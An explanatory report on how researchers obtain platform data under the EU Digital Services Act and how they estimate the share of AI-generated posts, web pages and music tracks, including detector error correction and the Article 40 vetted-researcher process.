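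Depending on the date of the check, between 32.5% and 42% of the vanished posts had already passed 100,000 plays, and 7% to 9.6% had passed a million. Political posts disappeared more often, with 53.57% still online at the last check, compared with 79.15% of other posts. This comparison rests on fewer than 400 political posts, probably far fewer, and platforms may remove more political material than usual just before an election. The direction of the difference is still plausible, since platforms take down posts that break their rules on misinformation or manipulation.

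Instagram Stories disappear after 24 hours and live streams end, usually before the tools have caught up, so neither TikTok's nor Meta's tool returns any of this public material. The sock puppets did not record these formats either, so the 75% and 50% figures leave them out and overstate how much the tools cover of what a user can see.

The study used only two accounts, both set up as adult men in Switzerland interested in politics, and a teenager interested in make-up would see a different mix of posts. This matters less than it would in a study of TikTok's recommendations, because Bekavac and Mayer only needed a list of posts that the platforms had shown to someone. The gaps could still be larger or smaller on other subjects. For example, TikTok's rule against returning posts by under-18s excluded only 0.64% of the posts in this sample, but it would ruin a study of what teenagers make with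 AI.

### What a study of AI would find in them

A researcher studying AI-made posts would first want to know which posts the platform has identified as AI-generated. Instagram sends the browser a field called "gen_ai_detection_method" and another whose name suggests a warning for high-risk AI content. Instagram doesn't document either field, so researchers can only guess their meanings from the names. The Meta Content Library returns neither, and TikTok's Research API also omits the platform's internal labels. Researchers who use the official tools therefore have to identify AI content by their own methods, and they can't check how much of it Instagram detects or whether labeled posts spread less than unlabeled ones.

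Researchers can use the view counts of individual posts to calculate the average views of AI posts and of all posts, two of the quantities needed to estimate a share of attention. These counts can lag by up to ten days. The lag would not change the ratio between the two averages if it affected all posts equally, but it will distort the ratio if AI posts gain views faster or come from newer accounts. Researchers can wait for the counts to settle, but some posts will have disappeared by then. On TikTok, about 18% to 23% of videos had disappeared within weeks.

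Deletion is probably a worse problem for research on AI than for research on most other subjects. If TikTok removed a network like the automated accounts that AI Forensics followed, the Research API would stop returning its videos, and researchers who had already downloaded them would have to delete their copies at the next refresh. A network that TikTok caught within 48 hours might never appear in the Research API. Estimates from these tools will thus tend to miss AI content that broke the rules.

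X's API should return Grok's public replies like any other posts, so a researcher with a large enough quota could collect both the questions and the answers. This makes Grok the easiest assistant for outsiders to study in ordinary use, although people may ask different things in public than in private. Meta AI leaves less public data. Instagram sends the browser a field for prompts that Meta AI suggests beside a post, but Meta's Content Library omits it, so researchers can't use the library to see where Instagram encouraged people to use the assistant.

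### Scraping and its legal risk

Scraping avoids many of these gaps because it records what a user sees, when the user sees it, including current view counts, Stories and the AI fields that the official tools drop. It is also the only way for outsiders to check the official tools, since finding out what a research API omits requires a second source. Bekavac and Mayer could do their audit only because they had scraped the feeds themselves.

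Bekavac and Mayer's audit conflicted with the platforms' rules. TikTok's research terms forbid scraping, and Meta's forbid automated collection outside the Content Library. Both also restrict combining research data with other data, which the audit had to do. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledged the conflict in print and argued that nobody could test the tools otherwise.

In its X decision, the Commission found a contractual ban on independent access "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12", Marsh and Seiling report. It also held that researchers who meet the conditions do not need to ask permission before collecting data, because waiting for an answer could be an undue delay. A platform may still detect the scraper and block it. The researcher would then have to show the company that she qualifies, and the company should let her continue, for example by exempting her internet address from its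 blocks.

However, the decision binds only X. The same reasoning should apply to TikTok and Instagram, but their terms remain in force, and a researcher who has signed them to get official access may face more liability for scraping than one who never applied. X's terms will say that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, which Bekavac and Palmieri distinguish from giving them a right to scrape. The published commitments also do not stop X from using technical barriers. According to Marsh and Seiling, X has been the platform most willing to sue researchers, and Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action in 2021.

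Data protection law applies to scraping any platform, because public posts contain personal data. Researchers have to collect only what the project needs and keep it secure. Article 40(12) does not protect researchers outside the EU who study something other than European risks, so they depend on the courts and contract law where they live.

### What the Commission has enforced

The fine on X was the Commission's first penalty under the DSA and followed a two-year investigation. Of the total, €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor archive of adverts. The Commission found that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications inadequately, set quotas too low and banned researchers from collecting data independently. It did not find that X had breached the rules on how long access lasts.

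X had to propose remedies or face daily penalties. Its first proposal was inadequate, but the European Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. Under this plan, X will give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and change its terms on scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account.

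X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. It has promised "appropriate volumes" of data, but neither X nor the Commission has said publicly what that means. Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will check only that a portal exists and that X has dropped the fee. They want the audit to compare what the API returns with what users see, which their own test shows is feasible. They also note that X changed auditors after receiving a critical report in an earlier round of DSA audits. Until the audit appears, the best evidence will come from researchers who apply for access and record what happens.

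A court ruling could still undo this arrangement. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to intervene. If X wins on the findings about researchers, the obligations behind its promises could change, and other platforms would have less reason to follow the Commission's reading of Article 40(12).

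The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had obstructed researchers and left them with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, and it can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments. Meta did this in November 2026, but only for another part of the case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* describes commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and does not mention researchers' access.

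### Suing a platform for access

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit group in Berlin, sued X in February 2025 for data on the coming German election. The Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide it within 72 hours of the filing, according to Euronews (2025), but lifted the order after a hearing in May. Heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that the judges accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA but did not think the case urgent enough for a temporary injunction.

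DRI went to court again before the 2026 Hungarian election, after X had refused another application. This time the regional court said it had no jurisdiction, and DRI appealed. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give DRI access to public data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the ruling from the winning side, as its writers work for DRI and the legal charity that backed the case.

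The appeal court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's argument that only individuals can be researchers and its description of DRI as an activist organisation. It also accepted a request for six months of data around an election as proportionate, which gives later applicants a benchmark. Because the court treated the refusal as a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue locally, DRI did not have to sue in Ireland, where X is registered and litigation is expensive.

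Other German courts need not follow the ruling, and courts elsewhere in the EU are even freer to depart from it. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court alongside the Commission. Suing also carries personal risks. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House Judiciary Committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, including some connected with DRI, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the DSA.

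For a study tied to an event, a lawsuit may still be the better option. The Commission's case against X will have taken about three years by the time X's remedies are due, while the Berlin appeal court ruled before the Hungarians voted. However, the court's order helped only one organisation with one project. Timing decided both of DRI's lawsuits, because German courts generally expect an applicant for an injunction to act within a month or two of learning about the problem. The second time, DRI therefore set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

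## Estimating how much content is made by AI

After collecting posts, pages or tracks through an API, a scraper or a court order, a researcher still has to work out which of them AI made. She must first decide what counts as AI-made. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, whereas Visokay and colleagues also counted web pages whose text AI had edited. She can then rely on what creators declare, on provenance data that AI tools leave in the files they produce, or on detectors that analyze the content itself.

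### What declarations and provenance data miss

Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let people label their own posts as AI-made. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) audited the AI labels on all four platforms, using scraped data because the official research APIs leave the labels out. Creators had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the only two platforms whose data showed who added a label. X does not require creators to declare AI content, and Instagram's requirement does not cover images. People who want to deceive are the least likely to label their posts, but honest creators also have a reason not to, because labelled posts can draw less engagement.

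Provenance data is a signal that the AI tool writes into the file, such as a metadata entry, a signed record under the industry standard C2PA, or an invisible watermark. A platform can read the signal at upload and add a label without relying on the creator's honesty. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark their tools' output in this way since August 2026, with a four-month grace period for tools already on the market.

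To test how well this works, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them in September 2026. Fifteen carried signals that anyone can read with free software. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. TikTok didn't label either of the two files made with OpenAI's tools, though Instagram and X labelled both. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. Someone who scrapes a video therefore often can't check its origin independently.

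Labels miss even more in ordinary use, where some creators strip the signals on purpose. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with keywords on risky subjects such as war and elections. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic or manipulated images and videos that could pass as genuine, but only 14 of these carried a platform label. Counting only labelled deepfakes would have put their share of the posts at 3.5%, when it was at least 11%. Because the study found so few deepfakes, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. The human coders also missed some AI material, since five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label.

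Label counts are also a poor guide to trends in AI content. In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads. The two tests used different files, but Instagram's labelling has probably improved a lot. If so, the number of labels would have risen sharply even if the amount of AI content had stayed the same.

### How detectors work

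Researchers can run a statistical detector on a text without help from its creator or the platform. Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known origin. Visokay et al. and Bestvater et al. both used one of these, Open Pangram. Others, such as Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable a text is, because AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Each detector produces a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text by mistake.

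The choice of detector can unintentionally change what counts as AI-made text. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text and Binoculars caught 73%. But on essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. A study that used Binoculars alone would mostly measure text that AI wrote by itself.

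Short texts are a particular problem for research on social media. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, which scored only texts of at least 200 characters and did not reliably recognise machine-written comments. Posts and comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22. For comments, this is weak evidence that AI-written text was rare on Reddit, since the detector would have missed the output of most modern models.

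### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of texts that a detector flags includes some human texts and leaves out some AI texts. If the researcher knows how often each error occurs, she can correct for both. The detection rate is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Then:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{true share} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

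Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose that a detector flags 5% of posts, catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The true share of AI posts is then (5% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 3.4%. It would be 4.5% if the false-positive rate were 1%, and 1.2% if the rate were 4%. At a rate of 5%, the true share would be zero, because false positives would account for all the flagged posts.

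When AI content is rare, the false-positive rate matters most, because nearly all posts are human and even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. The detection rate matters more as AI content becomes common. If a detector flags 30% of all posts and wrongly flags 2% of human posts, the true share of AI posts is about 32% if it catches 90% of them and about 48% if it catches 60%.

The corrected share describes the whole sample and doesn't show which flags are wrong. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the example with 2% false positives gives 500 flagged posts, of which about 307 are AI-made and 193 are human-made. A researcher who used the average views of all 500 as the average for AI posts would be including many human posts. A better method is to calculate the share of all views that went to flagged posts and apply the same correction to it. This assumes that the detector makes errors as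 often on popular posts as on obscure ones, which she should check.

### Error rates from the wrong texts

The formula gives an accurate estimate only if its error rates are accurate, and researchers often take these from a benchmark, a standard set of texts of known origin. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On real web pages, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of human texts in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In the example above, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.5% would cut the estimated AI share from 4.5% to 0.6%.

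They found this out by running the open detector on pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. To check that the flagged pages weren't early AI writing, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which the open detector had flagged. The open detector's false flags tended to cluster on the same websites, which suggests page templates triggered them. Other researchers can copy the method by running their detector on pre-ChatGPT posts from the platform they are studying.

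Old pages are an imperfect control because websites and human writing have changed since 2022, and the detector's error rate may have changed with them. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and estimated 23.6% for August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how fast the rate could drift. The data were not enough to tell this version from the main one. The narrow interval therefore understates the uncertainty, though every version that allowed AI use to vary over time showed a large rise.

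Measuring the detection rate requires text that researchers know AI wrote, so old pages can't be used for it. Two of the main test sets contain mostly text from models of around 2023, so they don't show whether newer models are easier or harder to detect. Detectors also do better on text similar to their training data. Open Pangram's average detection rate on fully AI-generated English text was 90% when Visokay and colleagues included a test set related to its training data, and 73% when they left it out. Using the higher rate would have understated the AI share by about a fifth.

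Language makes an even larger difference. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English test set, half its rate in English. If it flags 8% of a set of non-English posts and has a false-positive rate of 1%, correcting with the English detection rate gives an AI share of 10%, while correcting with the non-English rate gives 20%. Correcting with the non-English rate also nearly triples any sampling error in the flagged share. This helps explain why the estimates for non-English pages ranged from 13% to 18% across versions of the model, while those for English pages stayed between 32% and 34%.

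Even the non-English rate is an average over the few languages in the test set, which doesn't include French, Spanish or Hungarian. Researchers who wanted to estimate what share of X posts about the 2026 Hungarian election were written by AI would first have to build their own test set.

### What recent studies found

Three recent studies of web text used detectors from the same company, Pangram, but their results differ widely.

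| Study | Sample | Detector | Share AI-generated or AI-edited | Corrected for detector error | Weighted by views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from Common Crawl, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English | 24% of all pages; 33% of English-only pages | Yes, both kinds of error | No; used links between sites as a stand-in |
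| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of pages; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release | No | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites from the Internet Archive, to mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% | No | No |

Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English pages at 33% and Bestvater and colleagues put it at 10%, even though both teams used the same archive and the same main detector. Part of the gap comes from which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded about 42% of what the archive had captured. They calculate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages without that filter. Another part comes from correcting for detector error. Bestvater and colleagues saw about 1% of pages flagged before ChatGPT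 existed, which is a fair estimate of their false-positive rate. If their detection rate was the 72% that Visokay and colleagues measured, the correction would raise their 10% to about 13%. That detection rate is uncertain because the teams chose their thresholds differently.

Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with the open one in 96% of cases. But two detectors that seldom flag anything will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Detectors from one company may also miss the same texts. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught.

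The 35% that Bestvater and colleagues found measures something different from the 35% that Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Dolezal and colleagues looked at websites that were new in mid-2025, while Bestvater and colleagues looked at all pages dated since November 2022, including those from the first months of ChatGPT, when few people were publishing AI text. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are probably mostly news and blog posts.

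There is less evidence on social media text, and it is older. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. A false-positive rate of 1% or 2% could account for much of that figure. The estimate is also too old to be good evidence about Reddit now.

### Uploads and attention

None of these studies could weight its results by views, because web archives record pages but not visits. Deezer can weight its results by streams because it runs its own detector on every new track and counts every stream. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company press release from October, reports that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive each day. They make up more than half of uploads on peak days, but their share of streams is still the 1% to 3% that Deezer reported in April.

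Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone used bots to play tracks and collect royalties. If that upper figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Only Deezer could have calculated the fraud rate, because the evidence is in its account records.

These figures can't stand in for other services. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce how often people hear them. The share of streams might be much higher on a service that promoted such tracks. The detector also has gaps. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers had acknowledged that it recognised only songs from certain generators and that people could get around it, though Deezer has since said that it generalises better. Any AI track it misses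 counts as human in both figures, and deliberately disguised tracks may well get more plays than the average.

The range of 1% to 3% is also too wide to show a trend. Deezer received nearly 30,000 AI tracks a day in August 2025, so uploads have roughly tripled. The share of streams could have tripled too without leaving the range.

The share of streams is also a poor measure of how many people hear AI music. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that 74% of streaming users believe they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some. The two percentages may describe different groups, since the survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries and the internal data come from Deezer alone. Still, AI music can reach most users and account for very little of their listening, because one track among hundreds puts someone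 in the 57%. Researchers can't get this number by asking listeners, since 97% of people in a blind test for an earlier Deezer survey, in November 2025, couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one.

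## Applying for internal data as a vetted researcher

To calculate for TikTok or Instagram what Deezer calculated for its streams, a researcher needs internal records, which she has a right to request under Article 40(4) of the DSA. Ohme and Seiling (2026) give logs of what users saw and records of moderation decisions as examples in *Finally, Access*. A Digital Services Coordinator vets her and her project and then formally asks the company for the data.

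Researchers expected to use this right from February 2024 but had to wait 20 months for the detailed rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), which took effect at the end of October 2025, covers the process from finding out what data exist to receiving them and sets deadlines for most of the steps.

### Reading the catalogue

Each designated service must publish a data catalogue describing the data researchers may request and how the company structures them. The catalogue should cover data on the risks the company identified in its yearly risk assessment and what it did about them. The company must also suggest how researchers should access each kind of data, though the regulator can choose another method. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data it leaves out.

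Companies began publishing their catalogues in November 2025. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, compared them and found little consistency. Meta and Google link to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables that favour numerical measures. Zalando offers the widest range, including documents on moderation and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of its service to different users. In the September 2026 keynote that Bruns wrote up, Katrin Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. A catalogue that mostly points to existing research APIs is little help to researchers applying under Article 40(4), because they use that route to get data the APIs omit.

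Other documents give better clues. Designated services must publish their risk assessments and audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search these documents and return passages with page references. If a risk assessment quotes an internal measurement, the company must have the data behind it. The code a service sends to the browser can also help. Bekavac and Mayer found an undocumented "gen_ai_detection_method" field by scraping Instagram, which suggests that Instagram records how it identified a post as AI-made. A researcher could cite the field in an application and ask for those records.

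### The seven conditions

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. The main conditions are in Article 40(8) of the DSA. The table combines them with the delegated regulation and *Article 40 DSA*, an FAQ from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, which decides most cases.

| Condition | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Affiliation | A contract or other legal tie to a research organisation. Civil-society groups that do scientific research for a public-interest mission may qualify |
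| Independence | No commercial interests that bear on the project. Disclosing such interests is not enough |
| Funding | Who pays, how much and for how long, including grants still under review |
| Security and privacy | Measures that suit the data requested, and a legal basis for using any personal data |
| Necessity and proportionality | Why the project needs these data for this period |
| Purpose | A contribution to understanding systemic risks in the EU and to assessing what the company does about them |
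| Publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time |

Necessity is probably the hardest condition to plan for. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, wants applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). If the data are available elsewhere, applicants have to explain why they still need them from the company. The delegated regulation accepts poor quality or an unsuitable format as possible reasons, so applicants can use audits of the official tools as evidence. For example, a researcher who wants a complete set of TikTok videos can cite the studies that found public posts missing from the Research API.

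Each application covers one service, so comparing AI content on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube takes three applications. Adding a team member, extending the access period or using the same data for a second project also requires a new application. It therefore makes sense to name everyone who might work on the data and ask for enough time at the start, though the regulator may ask whether a longer period is proportionate.

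### From application to access

A researcher can apply to the regulator in her institution's country or in the country where the company has its EU base, but the regulator where the company is based makes the decision. When the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran wrote *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*, that was Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán for 15 of the 25 services on the Commission's list. The Irish regulator encourages EU researchers to apply in their own country because it expects many applications. The regulator there makes an initial assessment and forwards the application, but its opinion does not bind the Irish regulator. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, Weller noted.

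| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The regulator where the company is based sends the company a request or refuses the application | 80 working days from filing; it can extend this if it gives reasons |
| The company asks for changes to the request | 15 days from receiving it |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days from that decision |
| The regulator, if it agrees to take part, and the company appoint a mediator and start | 20 working days |
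| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days |
| The company gives access | The date set in the request |

The 80 working days start when the researcher files, so they include any time the home regulator takes. If the company uses every step and access waits for all of them, the process takes about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. Researchers studying an election would need to start most of a year ahead.

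The formal demand to the company is called a reasoned request. It states what data the company must provide, on what terms, and when access starts and ends. The regulator must publish an overview of each request on the portal, so other researchers will be able to see which descriptions of data a regulator has accepted.

The company can ask for changes only by arguing that it does not have the data, for example because it never recorded them or because they are encrypted, or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the terms of access already prevent it. Commercial interests can justify stricter terms but not an automatic refusal.

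Mediation is voluntary, and the company pays for it. Either side can go to court at any point during mediation. If mediation fails, the regulator's last decision stands. A company that believes the researcher has no right to any data may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson.

The regulator decides whether the company sends the data to the researcher or lets her analyse them in a secure environment, run by the company or someone else. The company must also supply the documents that explain the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. Unless the reasoned request allows it, the company can't dictate when researchers refresh or delete data, or stop them from using standard analytical tools. These terms are much better than those of the official research tools. The preamble also mentions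 combining the data with other sources, which Meta and TikTok restrict in their own programmes. A researcher could therefore propose linking survey answers about beliefs to records of what each participant saw, although she would need a strong privacy plan.

Researchers can't share the data with anyone outside the application, including a journal's reviewers, which will cause trouble when they publish. Reviewers could check the code and the reasoning, but another team that wanted to rerun the analysis would have to submit its own application for the data.

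### The first applications

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at two Dutch universities, describe applying on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and one legal scholar wanted to study how influencer marketing and live streams on TikTok had amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that were hard to collect because of problems with TikTok's API, and for internal data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

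They filed with the Dutch regulator, and the Irish one refused on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit. The application failed five of the seven conditions:

- The team had not proved its status as researchers.
- It had said too little about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It had not sufficiently justified the data and the period it asked for.
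- It had not explained well enough what it would publish, given the data protection concerns.

The first failure looks odd for people employed full time at universities, but they had submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator assesses. They had also followed the data management standards that had won them research grants, and these were too low for the regulator. By elimination, the team met the funding and purpose requirements. The regulator seems to have accepted that paid political content on TikTok is a systemic risk, and the failures mostly concerned evidence and paperwork. Later applicants now have the regulator's guidance, which MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported on 20 February, a day after the refusal.

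Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat the application as their institution's and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If researchers from several universities apply together, the universities may need contracts that settle who is liable for a data breach. Weller also listed ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security, among the requirements. Small non-profit groups will find this much harder than large universities will.

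By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and AI features were among the main subjects. A Commission official said in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had access yet but regulators were getting closer to granting it. Weller reported on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any applications.

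The normal 80 working days had run out by then for all 49 applications, so regulators must have refused them, extended the deadline or asked for more information, unless applicants withdrew. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval, so many of the cases are probably still open. No regulator appears to have announced an approval since. An approval should be easy to spot, because the portal would show an overview of the request.

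### Why the vetting is strict

When the Commission was drafting the rules, companies objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently. Weller pointed out, much as Bekavac and Palmieri did about X, that the same companies regularly sell data. That reply is weaker for a log of everything a person saw or asked, which can reveal their health or politics and which companies rarely sell in that form. The companies can also cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

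Regulators have their own reason to be careful because, as Goanta and Iamnitchi stress, an approval is an administrative decision that a company can challenge in court, so the file behind it has to hold up under hostile scrutiny. X, for example, took Coimisiún na Meán to the High Court over how it deals with user complaints, arguing that the regulator was exceeding its powers. X lost in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). A company will probably challenge one of the first reasoned requests, and a weak application would give it an easy win that could affect later cases.

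The Irish regulator also has a lot of other work. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator forwarded 255 user complaints to other countries in 2025, 237 of them to Ireland, according to the Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). For data access, the Irish regulator must assess trade secrets, data security and research methods, and it can consult outside experts. Matheson notes that it must also end a researcher's access if they no longer meet the conditions.

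De Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, interpret the slow procedures and the companies' resistance as a sign that regulation has begun to limit platforms' power. They want researchers to keep applying instead of asking for a redesign. Their interpretation is plausible, since companies would have little reason to resist a rule that had no effect. But for the first year, outsiders would see much the same delays and resistance under a rule that never produced any data. Delay is also a problem for research on AI because a feature can change several times while an application is pending.

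### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell argues that companies have used this gap to push for a narrow meaning. In a consultation in late 2024, Booking.com and Amazon wanted the word to cover only quantitative raw datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to log something they do not yet record.

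The Commission's examples in Recital 13 of the delegated regulation go well beyond what Booking.com and Amazon wanted. They include what individual users saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, A/B test results, and records of changes to moderation systems. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding. However, Coimisiún na Meán also says that researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions. Researchers should therefore be able to request qualitative material such as internal guidelines. Annabell worries that those who work with such material will still be at a disadvantage if the catalogues' focus on quantitative data becomes the norm.

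Meta's objection has more support in the rules, since a company can ask for changes to a request by saying that the data do not exist. With AI assistants, it can be hard to decide whether data exist. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of ChatGPT users' election questions are about postal ballots. OpenAI holds the conversations but may never have sorted them by subject, and it could argue that sorting them means creating new data. The researcher could avoid this argument by asking to sort a random sample of conversations herself in a secure environment, but she would then be asking to read private messages. The question will become practical after January 2027, when OpenAI's duties begin. Regulators would have until about the end of April to decide on an application filed in early January.

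A more basic problem is that researchers must describe records they have never seen. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to using Article 40. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) explains that if researchers must justify every field in advance to show that the data is necessary and proportionate, they can only study problems they already suspect. For example, a keyword search for posts about an election misses posts that use words the researchers didn't think to include.

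Botero Arcila and colleagues therefore argue for access to system-level data, which describe how a whole service works over a period. Examples could include total views by type of content or a random sample of everything users saw. An early draft of the delegated regulation would have required companies to give an overview of their data inventory, but the final version requires only the catalogue. Broad access would be particularly useful for studying AI content, because a random sample of views would show what share went to AI-made posts, including those that labels and keywords miss. A broad request is likely to be challenged as disproportionate, but a researcher could partly answer this by asking for a large dataset with few details about each user.

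### A request about AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first applications in the week the rules took effect. According to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. It filed with the German regulator, but the Irish regulator decides because Google has its EU base in Ireland. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, and the outcome of this one does not appear to be public.

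The application's research purpose is a strong point, since it concerns a designated search engine and a risk to media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch may need to explain its independence more fully. A month before applying, it had joined an alliance that complained to the German regulator about Overviews and called them a "Traffic Killer". The alliance included media industry organisations, which have a financial stake in the findings. Campaigning alongside publishers is different from being paid by them, but the application should explain this.

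The choice of data matters most. Google could answer AlgorithmWatch's question with two totals, the number of searches that led to a website and the number that did not. These would show how common each outcome is but not whether Overviews caused it, because Google shows them on some kinds of searches more than others. A useful search-level log would contain the following for each search:

- the date, country, language and subject of the search
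- whether an Overview appeared, and which sites it cited
- whether the user clicked on a result, and which site it led to
- whether the user searched again soon afterwards

With such a log, a researcher could compare the same kinds of searches before and after Google introduced Overviews. But other things changed in the meantime, such as how many people ask ChatGPT instead. Google's own experiments would give better evidence. Weller said that platforms test new features all the time, and Google probably tried Overviews on a random group of users before the full launch. A researcher could ask for the clicks of the groups with and without Overviews and use the random assignment to measure the effect, as Agarwal and Sen did with their volunteers.

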